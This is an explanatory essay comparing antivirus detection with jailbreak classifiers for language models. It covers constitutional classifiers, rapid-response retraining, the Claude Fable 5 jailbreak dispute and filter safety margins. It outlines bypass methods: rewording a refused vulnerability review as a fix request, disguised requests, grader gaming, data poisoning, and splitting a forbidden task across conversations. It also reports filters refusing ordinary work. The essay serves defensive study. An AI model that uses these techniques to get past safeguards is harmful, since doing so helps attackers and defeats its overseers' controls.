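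Staff first confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Some of the harmless samples closely resemble the attack. If the attack disguises requests in a new way, for instance, the system applies the same disguise to harmless requests so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. Another program checks the samples and adjusts the mix to target the kind of mistake the current classifier makes. The system then retrains the classifier, tests it and decides whether it needs more work.

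An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The company is reporting on its own product. The update times probably leave out the time needed to notice a threat, since an update starts only after staff have confirmed it. The system also needs far more examples than the single one in Peng and colleagues' test.

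The classifier has only 1.7 billion parameters, which makes retraining quicker. The threats included gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty, where a filter can miss some cases without causing a disaster. A developer guarding against biological weapons may want to test an update for longer.

Developers can also generate new attacks instead of waiting for users to find them. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a filter with an automated attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks, and trains the filter on the results. The filter caught an average of 95% of harmful content across nine benchmarks, more than the other filters tested. But the benchmarks contain known attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would stop a person who invents an attack the automated attacker hasn't tried.

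*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can corrupt the examples a rapid-response system learns from, so that the new classifier blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through. According to the paper, developers already use such systems, including in Anthropic's safeguards. A faster update is therefore safer only if the developer also checks the training data.

### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

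Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon's report of a jailbreak reached the White House two days after the Fable 5 release.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers gave Fable open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted some. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked it to do that instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes,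 in several manual steps.

The US government acted within about a day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

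The order imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone at about 10 p.m.

#### Was it a dangerous bypass?

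The government treated the report as evidence of a national security threat. Officials told Axios that Mythos had reached a level of capability that no other model on the market had, which made bypassing Fable's safeguards more serious than bypassing another model's. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports this account and a claim that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

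Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic had said publicly that a jailbreak was possible. It replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so government recalls over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government had explicitly approved the launch.

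Anthropic argued that the technique was minor. Its filter blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got requests in this margin past the filter but did not reach the dangerous capabilities. Weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code that Fable had produced.

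Moussouris went further and said there had been no bypass. Programmers who defend a system need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She argued that Anthropic could not block this without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. But Kahn also points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

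The published evidence supports Anthropic's claim that this demonstration gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what other people could do with the technique, because the researchers used known or planted vulnerabilities. If weaker models can find those, the test cannot show whether the technique would unlock Fable's greater abilities on harder code. The government was worried about those abilities, but it has not published evidence that anyone gained access to them.

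#### The fix and its cost

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 with a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

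The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris, whose opinion Anthropic had sought during the dispute, criticises its solution in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that coding and debugging are the everyday work of people who protect software, and that most of them will never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers can use open-weight models or other companies' products instead.

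Anthropic later moved somewhat closer to her position. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version of the model could be used to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The company expected its cybersecurity filter to trigger about 60% less often per session. Part of this reduction comes from allowing work that the old filter was meant to block, so the 60% figure does not measure how much more accurate the filter became.

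The episode shows that it can be hard to decide what a filter update should achieve. An antivirus analyst rarely has to ask whether a file that steals passwords should be allowed to run. With Fable, Anthropic could train a classifier to recognise the reported technique, but people who had read the same report disagreed about whether Anthropic should do so.

### Early victims and the first success

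An AI developer can deliver an update much faster than an antivirus vendor. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers where the developer or its cloud partners run the filter, so a new classifier can protect all users as soon as they switch it on. Users don't have to wait for a download, as G Data's customers did during the Sober.C outbreak. The hours to ship in the exposure-window formula therefore fall almost to zero, unless the developer releases the update gradually.

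A developer can also withdraw the whole model. Fable's users lost access less than five hours after the government's order arrived. An antivirus vendor has no comparable option, because it can't turn off the computers the malware is attacking. Shutting down a model stops every jailbreak of it but also all legitimate use, so it makes sense only in an emergency.

These advantages matter less if the first successful attack does most of the damage. Antivirus vendors often get their first sample from a victim, but the resulting signature protects many other customers and greatly reduces the total harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response likewise works best when each failure does limited harm and the developer has time to fix the problem before much more occurs. It may not be enough when a single harmful answer can directly cause great damage.

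Suppose each successful jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, independently of the others. If 100 attempts succeed before the developer updates the filter, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a faster update limits this to 10 successes, the chance falls to about 10%. This is a large improvement, but 10% is still far too high a risk for something like a biological weapon. If a single success is certain to cause the catastrophe, a faster update helps only if it arrives before that success.

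Antivirus software can sometimes repair some of the damage by removing malware that a new signature finds on the computer, but an AI developer can't take back an answer that the user has already read and copied.

The severity of this problem depends on what an attacker needs from the model. Peng and colleagues point out that some harmful projects may require many exchanges over a long period, so a developer that notices the first few could block the jailbreak before the attacker has everything. Attackers may also try a new jailbreak on milder requests before using it for something dangerous, which would give the developer an earlier warning. If most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and report them, the developer may hear of a technique before anyone misuses it. Developers can encourage such reports, for example by paying rewards. They have less influence over what attackers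 try to do with a model, so Peng and colleagues call for more research into how misuse happens.

Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock for urgent cases. It has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe category of a scale it is drafting with other companies. These measures should speed up the response to reported jailbreaks, but they can't prevent harm from a technique that nobody has reported.

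This is why Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked and let more through only after several weeks of work on the classifier. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

This reverses the usual order in antivirus work. A vendor that relies on signatures lets unfamiliar files run and adds a detection when one turns out to be malicious. Anthropic blocked unfamiliar biology requests and added exceptions when it was confident that they were harmless. Early mistakes under the antivirus approach harm the victims of an attack, while those under Anthropic's approach block legitimate users, such as biologists who still can't use Fable for professional research.

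## How antivirus learned to detect unseen malware

An attacker who changes a file every few hours can stay ahead of even fast signature updates, so antivirus vendors also try to detect malware that nobody has sent them yet. *Heuristic Analysis* (Harley and Lee, 2012), a white paper from the antivirus vendor ESET, explains that some of the first antivirus programs already did this by blocking virus-like behaviour or looking for suspicious changes in files, rather than searching for specific viruses. Later products combine several methods because each one misses some malware that another can detect.

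### From family signatures to suspicious traits

A family signature is a pattern that matches many related files, including some that do not exist yet. An analyst derives it from code that several samples share, and the scanner reports the family's name when a file matches. ESET advertises that one such signature can detect thousands of variants.

Attackers can try to break up the shared code by inserting instructions that do nothing. Harley and Lee note that a scanner can allow for this with rules that skip extra bytes between the parts of a pattern. But a family signature can't detect malware that shares no code with earlier samples.

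Heuristic scoring doesn't need a sample of the malware. Frans Veldman built it into his scanner, TbScan, in the 1990s. In *Heuristic Anti-Virus Technology*, he observes that an experienced analyst can often recognise a virus within seconds. Ordinary programs tend to start by reading the user's options or clearing the screen, while viruses start by searching for other program files or decrypting themselves.

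TbScan's rules were based on this experience. It read a program's instructions, listed the program's suspicious abilities, and added up the values assigned to them. If the total exceeded a threshold, the scanner reported a possible virus. Formatting a disk had a high value because few ordinary programs do it, while staying in memory, which many do, had a low one.

Suppose the threshold is 10. A program that searches for other program files (5 points), writes to the disk without going through the operating system (4) and stays in memory (2) scores 11 and triggers an alarm. A disk utility that writes directly to the disk and stays in memory scores only 6.

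Harmless programs sometimes score too high. LoadHi, a tool for managing a computer's memory, had five suspicious traits and set off an alarm in an early version of TbScan. It needed all five to do its job, but the scanner couldn't identify what that job was. Veldman added exceptions for programs like this and made the scanner list the reasons for an alarm, so that users could judge for themselves. For example, the ability to format disks is necessary in a disk formatter but probably a sign of infection in a word processor. Veldman admits that only an advanced user can make this judgement.

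On a collection of 7,210 infected files, TbScan's signatures detected 97.9% and its heuristics 89.7%. Together they missed only 16 files, about as many as expected if the two methods made their mistakes independently. The heuristics therefore detected about the same share of the files that the signatures missed as of the rest. However, Veldman was testing his own product on viruses that researchers had already collected, so the result is weak evidence of how well the heuristics would detect viruses written after the scanner's release.

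### Running a program to see what it does

A scanner that only reads a file can miss encrypted malicious code. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how virus authors developed this disguise. Like a packed file, an encrypted virus carries a short routine that restores its real code. Most such viruses use a different key for each copy. If Kettle, the invented program from the signature examples, shifted each letter of its label by one place, KETTLE would become LFUUMF. A shift of two places would give MGVVNG, so a pattern taken from one copy would not match the other.

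At first, the decryption routine stayed the same, so vendors could use it as a signature. Virus authors responded with polymorphic viruses, which write a new decryption routine for every copy. The most complex ones could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines. Some vendors wrote a separate detection program for each of these viruses, but this took a lot of skilled work and often caused false positives.

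An emulator gets around the encryption by running the suspicious file on a simulated computer, where the virus decrypts itself. The scanner periodically searches the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. Once decryption finishes, the original virus code is in memory and the scanner can identify it by name. The complexity of the encryption makes little difference, because the virus must undo it before it can spread.

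Nachenberg, who worked at the antivirus vendor Symantec, reports that emulation cut the time needed to add detection for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours.

The main difficulty is deciding when to stop emulating a file. Most files are clean, and a scanner that emulated each of them for five minutes would be too slow to use. If it stops too soon, it may miss a virus that begins with a long series of useless instructions. The simulated computer can also differ from the victim's. For example, a virus written for an older processor might fail to decrypt itself on a simulated newer one, and simulating every type of processor would take too long.

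A behaviour monitor instead watches programs on the customer's own computer. It compares a record of each program's actions, such as opening, changing or deleting files, with rules for harmful behaviour, and warns the user or stops the program if they match. According to Harley and Lee, traditional monitors looked for replication and damage. Replication is strong evidence of a virus, but damage can be harder to recognise. For example, a keylogger, which records everything someone types, acts the same way whether it is spying on the user or running with the user's consent.

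### Why no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved that no program can always distinguish viruses from other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, uses a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. It examines any program and answers "virus" if that program infects others, and "not a virus" if it doesn't.
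2. An attacker writes a program, P, that contains a copy of D. When P starts, it uses D to examine P itself.
3. If D answers "virus", P exits without infecting anything. P is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. P is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. Both possible answers are wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to signatures, heuristics and any method invented later. Cohen argues that watching behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A compiler, which translates source code into a working program, can compile a new version of itself. This fits Cohen's definition of a virus, although the compiler is doing its normal job. A compiler's behaviour depends on the code it receives, so a perfect monitor would also have to judge that code perfectly.

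But the theorem only rules out a detector that makes neither kind of mistake. A scanner can avoid missing any viruses by blocking every program, or avoid false positives by blocking none. Useful scanners fall between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't limit how rarely they make mistakes on the programs people actually run. Cohen suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to detect most viruses.

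Chess and White (2000) show in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that a particular virus can be impossible to detect without errors, although Cohen had also thought that a vendor could always find a way to detect any one virus. They describe a virus that replaces part of its own code with a random program each time it spreads. For any detector a vendor writes, some possible version of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector predicts, just as P does. Even a vendor that had a copy of the virus and understood it completely couldn't write a perfect detector for it.

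Chess and White nevertheless expect little practical effect. Customers are unlikely to object if the detector wrongly flags a program that is almost identical to the virus but never spreads. Vendors need to catch every working copy of a virus while flagging almost no harmless programs that exist on real computers, and neither proof rules that out. Chess and White think Cohen's theorem is mainly useful in practice for dismissing any product that supposedly detects all viruses, known and unknown.

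Real attackers can use services like Scan4you to test their malware in private, so they don't need to put a scanner inside it. Cohen foresaw a similar problem with scoring, where an attacker who knows the threshold can keep a virus's score below it.

### Testing scanners on newer malware

A tester can measure how well a scanner detects new malware by stopping its updates and testing it on malware that appears afterward. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, did this for years in what it called retrospective tests. It froze 16 products on 4 August 2008 and tested them on samples it received from then until the end of the month, according to WeLiveSecurity's *AV-Comparatives retrospective test and a word about false positives* (2008). The products had no signatures made from these samples, so they could detect the malware only by more general methods.

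AV-Comparatives also counted false positives, since a vendor could otherwise do well by flagging almost everything. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that in one test, Avira's product detected the most malware by some margin but lost marks for false positives.

As vendors updated their products more often, a test lasting several weeks became less realistic. By August 2009, AV-Comparatives was using over 23,000 samples from a single week, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009). AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) shortened the period to about a day. The laboratory froze the products on 1 March and tested them on 4,138 samples that appeared around 2 March. It warns that the shorter period made detection rates higher than in earlier tests, so the results can't be used to tell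 whether the products had improved.

The 2012 test added a second stage for behaviour monitoring. If a product's heuristics missed a sample, the testers ran the sample to see whether the product's behaviour monitor would stop it. Eleven vendors chose to take part in this stage. The table shows seven of the products tested.

| Product | Detected by heuristics | With behaviour monitoring | False alarms |
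|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo | 95% | Did not take part | 149 |
| Kaspersky | 90% | 97% | 9 |
| ESET | 87% | 87% | 2 |
| BitDefender | 82% | 97% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 77% | Did not take part | 0 |
| PC Tools | 53% | 82% | 22 |
| AhnLab | 47% | Did not take part | 64 |

Qihoo had the highest detection rate from heuristics and the most false alarms, as one would expect from a product with a low threshold. But AhnLab detected the least and still had many false alarms, so the threshold can't explain all the differences, and some vendors had better rules.

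Behaviour monitoring helped PC Tools and BitDefender a lot, but four of the eleven products gained nothing from it. Some monitors only gave a warning, or removed a file the malware had created but left the malware running. AV-Comparatives prefers products to detect malware before it runs, because a monitor may act only after some harm has occurred.

AV-Comparatives cut the number of samples in its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) to 1,200 so that vendors had time to check the results. The products stopped between 57% and 98% of the malware. A product received half a point for each sample where it left the decision to the user. eScan did this for 348 samples and scored 85%. An eScan user who always chose to block would have stopped almost all the malware, while one who always chose to allow would have stopped only 71%.

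Critics called the tests unfair because they cut products off from their vendors' servers. AV-Comparatives replied that some cloud-based products still missed many of the samples weeks or months later, even when connected. It added that the servers mostly recognised known malware and that many companies blocked the connection anyway. This was a good defence in 2012, but it has weakened as vendors such as Microsoft have moved more of their analysis online. The latest test listed on AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page is from 2015.

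### How trained classifiers lose accuracy

Veldman chose TbScan's rules by hand, but a classifier can learn its rules from examples. Researchers give it the features of a large number of programs, each labelled harmful or harmless. For an Android app, the features might include the permissions it requests, the system functions it uses and the web addresses in its code. Training determines how much each feature counts towards the verdict. The classifier then scores new programs much as TbScan did, although some classifiers combine the features in more complicated ways than addition.

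Research papers have reported near-perfect results for such classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that many of these results were inflated by how researchers split their data. If the split is random, the classifier may train on apps newer than those in the test, or on close relatives of the malware in the test. A deployed classifier has neither advantage against a new malware family.

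Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware, and used them to retest two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With training and test apps chosen at random, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they were trained on 2014 apps and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A third classifier, based on deep learning, scored 0.64 on the same test.

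Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, studied the same problem over a much longer period. They assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained four classifiers on apps from the first two years. This table shows the results for the one that did best on apps from the training period:

| Date of the test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
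|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1% |

The classifier missed far more malware over time, but its false alarms did not increase. A vendor that relied on customers' complaints about false alarms could therefore fail to notice the problem. The decline was uneven, as the classifier did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018, then got sharply worse between 2023 and 2024. No sensible vendor would leave a classifier unchanged for a decade, so these numbers show the decline that updates have to prevent, not how well commercial products perform.

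*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad et al., 2017) proposes a way to find the verdicts that an ageing classifier is most likely to get wrong. The software compares each new app with the training apps in the class the classifier chose, and counts how many of them fit that class as badly as the new app or worse. If very few do, the new app is unlike the training data, and the software sets it aside for an analyst.

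Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, tested the Drebin classifier using 5,560 malicious and 123,435 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012. The classifier caught 92% of the malware when it was trained and tested on apps from this collection, but only 36% when it was tested on 9,000 apps from another collection, which ran to 2014. Age may not explain the whole difference, since the two collections also came from different sources.

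Transcend set aside 2,627 of the 9,000 apps, and the classifier caught 76% of the malware among the rest. It caught the same 1,610 malicious apps as before, but the percentage rose because Transcend had removed 2,386 malicious apps that the classifier had missed. The practical benefit came from retraining. After Jordaney added the set-aside apps to the training data with correct labels, the classifier caught 94% of the malware in a new batch.

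*Trident* (2026) notes that regular retraining is slow and expensive because experts have to provide those labels. Pendlebury and colleagues tested how much a small number of labels would help. Each month, they labelled the 1% of apps that the classifier was least sure about and added them to the training data, for a total of 709 apps over two years. This raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all of the roughly 72,000 raised it to 0.82, so the 1% provided more than half of that improvement.

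An average company could probably label about that many. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that a company can review about 80 a day by hand, or 0.8%. Both estimates are several years old. Pendlebury and colleagues also found that retrained classifiers could still do better in some periods than in others.

### The actions malware needs to perform

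Attackers can easily change many of the features these classifiers use. Malware can contact a different web address or request another permission and still steal the same passwords. Jordaney points out that superficial changes are enough to evade a detector that relies on superficial features. Attackers have to change much more to evade a detector that recognises the malware's core behaviour.

Malware has to take certain actions to do harm. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has to encrypt them. A virus has to copy itself, and a password thief has to read passwords and send them somewhere. An attacker can disguise the code for these actions in countless ways, but there are far fewer ways to carry them out. Emulators and behaviour monitors look for the actions, so they can detect malware whose code nobody has seen before. Veldman similarly argued that teenagers with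 basic programming skills could change a virus enough to escape a signature, but that avoiding all the abilities heuristics treat as suspicious took much more knowledge.

*Moirae* (2026) provides some recent evidence that behaviour changes more slowly than code. The system runs Android apps and uses AI agents to judge what they do, without first training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison probably favours *Moirae*, because the AI models it uses may have learned about this malware from texts published after it appeared.

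*Moirae* still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. Some malicious apps act only under certain conditions, such as on a particular kind of device, and these conditions may not occur during a test. Malware can also wait until an emulator has stopped. But it eventually has to act on the victim's computer, where a behaviour monitor may still stop it. Developers of language models often can't stop misuse at this later stage, because the model may output only text, and any harmful action happens later, where they can't see it.

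## Why the attacks on language models are open-ended

Attackers can word a harmful request to a language model in any way the model understands. Developers therefore train classifiers to recognise dangerous subjects, hoping to also catch requests worded in new ways.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of its method, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the version that replaced it.

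### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's researchers start by writing a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the allowed categories, the classifier might learn to flag all chemistry.

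The researchers then generate training examples with a language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these texts and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, alone or in combination. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it to invent new ones, including attacks that unfold over a long conversation. Finally, they add a large collection of harmless texts from outside contractors.

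An antivirus analyst needs captured samples to write a signature for a malware family, but Anthropic writes the rules first and generates samples from them, so its filters can cover a topic before anyone has tried an attack involving it.

For the 2025 system, the researchers used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier rescores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word) to predict whether the finished reply will be harmful. Users can therefore start reading at once, without waiting for the classifier to check the complete reply.

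### Two tests of the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and told them how the system worked. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400.

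Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their attempts. Many of the best-scoring reports took advantage of the automatic grading. Some participants reworded the question until it was almost innocent, and others got very long replies that happened to mention many of the facts the grader checked for.

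The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, so no company could have released it.

For a second test, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content. They tested these with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts built from techniques absent from the training data. The model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

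The 95% figure is good evidence that a classifier can recognise kinds of disguise it has not seen. But the automated attacks were fixed in advance, while a person can keep adjusting an attack until it works. The human attackers faced only the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate. The 2025 results therefore don't show that a filter with an acceptable refusal rate could withstand thousands of hours of human effort.

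### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues provided better evidence on that point. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, and then added a probe, which greatly reduced the compute the system needed.

The probe computes a score for each token by multiplying the numbers inside the language model by learned weights and adding up the results. During training, it averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. The probe adds very little computation because the language model has already produced the numbers it uses. For one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

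When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so using both catches more than using either alone. For the same reason, Veldman's scanner gained from combining signatures with heuristics.

| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary requests refused |
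|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older system added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the newest system would add less than 1%.

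The evidence on security is more limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, but they found too few bypasses to show whether it is stronger than the previous two systems. Participants in the reward programme also failed to find a technique that got fully detailed answers to every question past the cascade of two classifiers. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

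Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design.

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5's similar two-stage filter on harmful exchanges about hacking and on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI's 2025 biology filter also had two stages, but the first only checked whether a conversation was about biology. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations as well as automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

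### Many ways to word one request

Malware authors can also produce an almost unlimited number of versions of a file. But an encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread, and an emulator can run it until the decrypted code appears. A disguised request never has to return to a plain form, because the model may work out what the user wants without writing it down. A filter therefore has to understand the disguise almost as well as the model does.

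Disguising a request can make a model's answers less accurate, however, whereas an encrypted virus works as well as an unencrypted one once it has decrypted itself. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult but harmless science questions, with and without two disguises. The model answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

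Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers, more training data and a wider range of disguises in that data generally improved detection. Together with the 95% result on unfamiliar techniques, this suggests that, of the ways attacks on language models differ from malware, classifiers handle varied wording best.

### Requests that are harmful only from some people

Antivirus vendors sometimes meet programs whose purpose depends on the user, such as a keylogger that may or may not have the computer owner's consent. In cybersecurity, language-model filters face this problem constantly. Anthropic divides the requests that Fable 5's filter has to judge into four categories:

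| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a vulnerability, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
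| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders benefit. Prohibited requests can also have defensive uses, but Anthropic judges that such requests help attackers far more.

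Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Because the testers imitate real attacks, their requests can look identical to a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and who has authorised it. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either, and an attacker can claim to have permission. The language model can't be relied on to recognise false claims. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

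The table also places the search for vulnerabilities in two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. When a programmer asks Fable to check some code, nobody may know yet whether it contains a flaw or how hard that flaw is to find, so the filter has to estimate how dangerous the answer would be before the answer exists.

How serious a jailbreak is also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

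#### The safety margin

Anthropic's answer to this uncertainty is its safety margin of probably harmless requests that the filter also blocks.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones normally score 70 or more. If the filter blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers scores by 20 points gets a request that would have scored 75 through. Lowering the threshold to 40 prevents this, because the disguised request still scores 55. The disguise now works only on requests that originally scored between 40 and 60, which are probably harmless. To get a dangerous request through, an attacker would normally need a disguise that lowers its score by at least 30 points.

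Real categories aren't ordered as neatly as these invented scores, but the example shows why Anthropic regarded Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It also shows that the protection blocks everyone whose harmless request scores between 40 and 70.

Anthropic set a wider margin around blocked uses for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5.1's filter lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks penetration testing and searches of compiled programs. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic also widened the margin around the uses that remained blocked.

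A margin reduces the risk of mistakes near the boundary, but it can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same request. More training can't either if the two conversations are identical. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic notes that scientists must grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

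The missing information has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic has set up verification programmes through which cybersecurity professionals and life scientists can apply for models with looser filters. This is more like a company authorising a penetration tester than anything an antivirus scanner does. The programmes help only people who apply and qualify, so Anthropic still has to decide what everyone else may ask.

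### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can divide a forbidden task into parts that a filter would allow. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that are harmless by themselves, such as encrypting a file. An attacker can ask for each function in a separate conversation and then assemble the program.

An attacker can ask a language model for a program in parts, over several conversations, and then assemble the answers. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never examines the complete program. Malware can also arrive in parts, but those parts have to work together on the victim's computer, where a behaviour monitor may be running.

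Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a task into parts works only if the attacker knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them. In an extreme case, a model that will write any single letter could supply every letter of a forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows the text. Dividing a task therefore helps an experienced programmer much more than a beginner who needs the model to explain the whole process.

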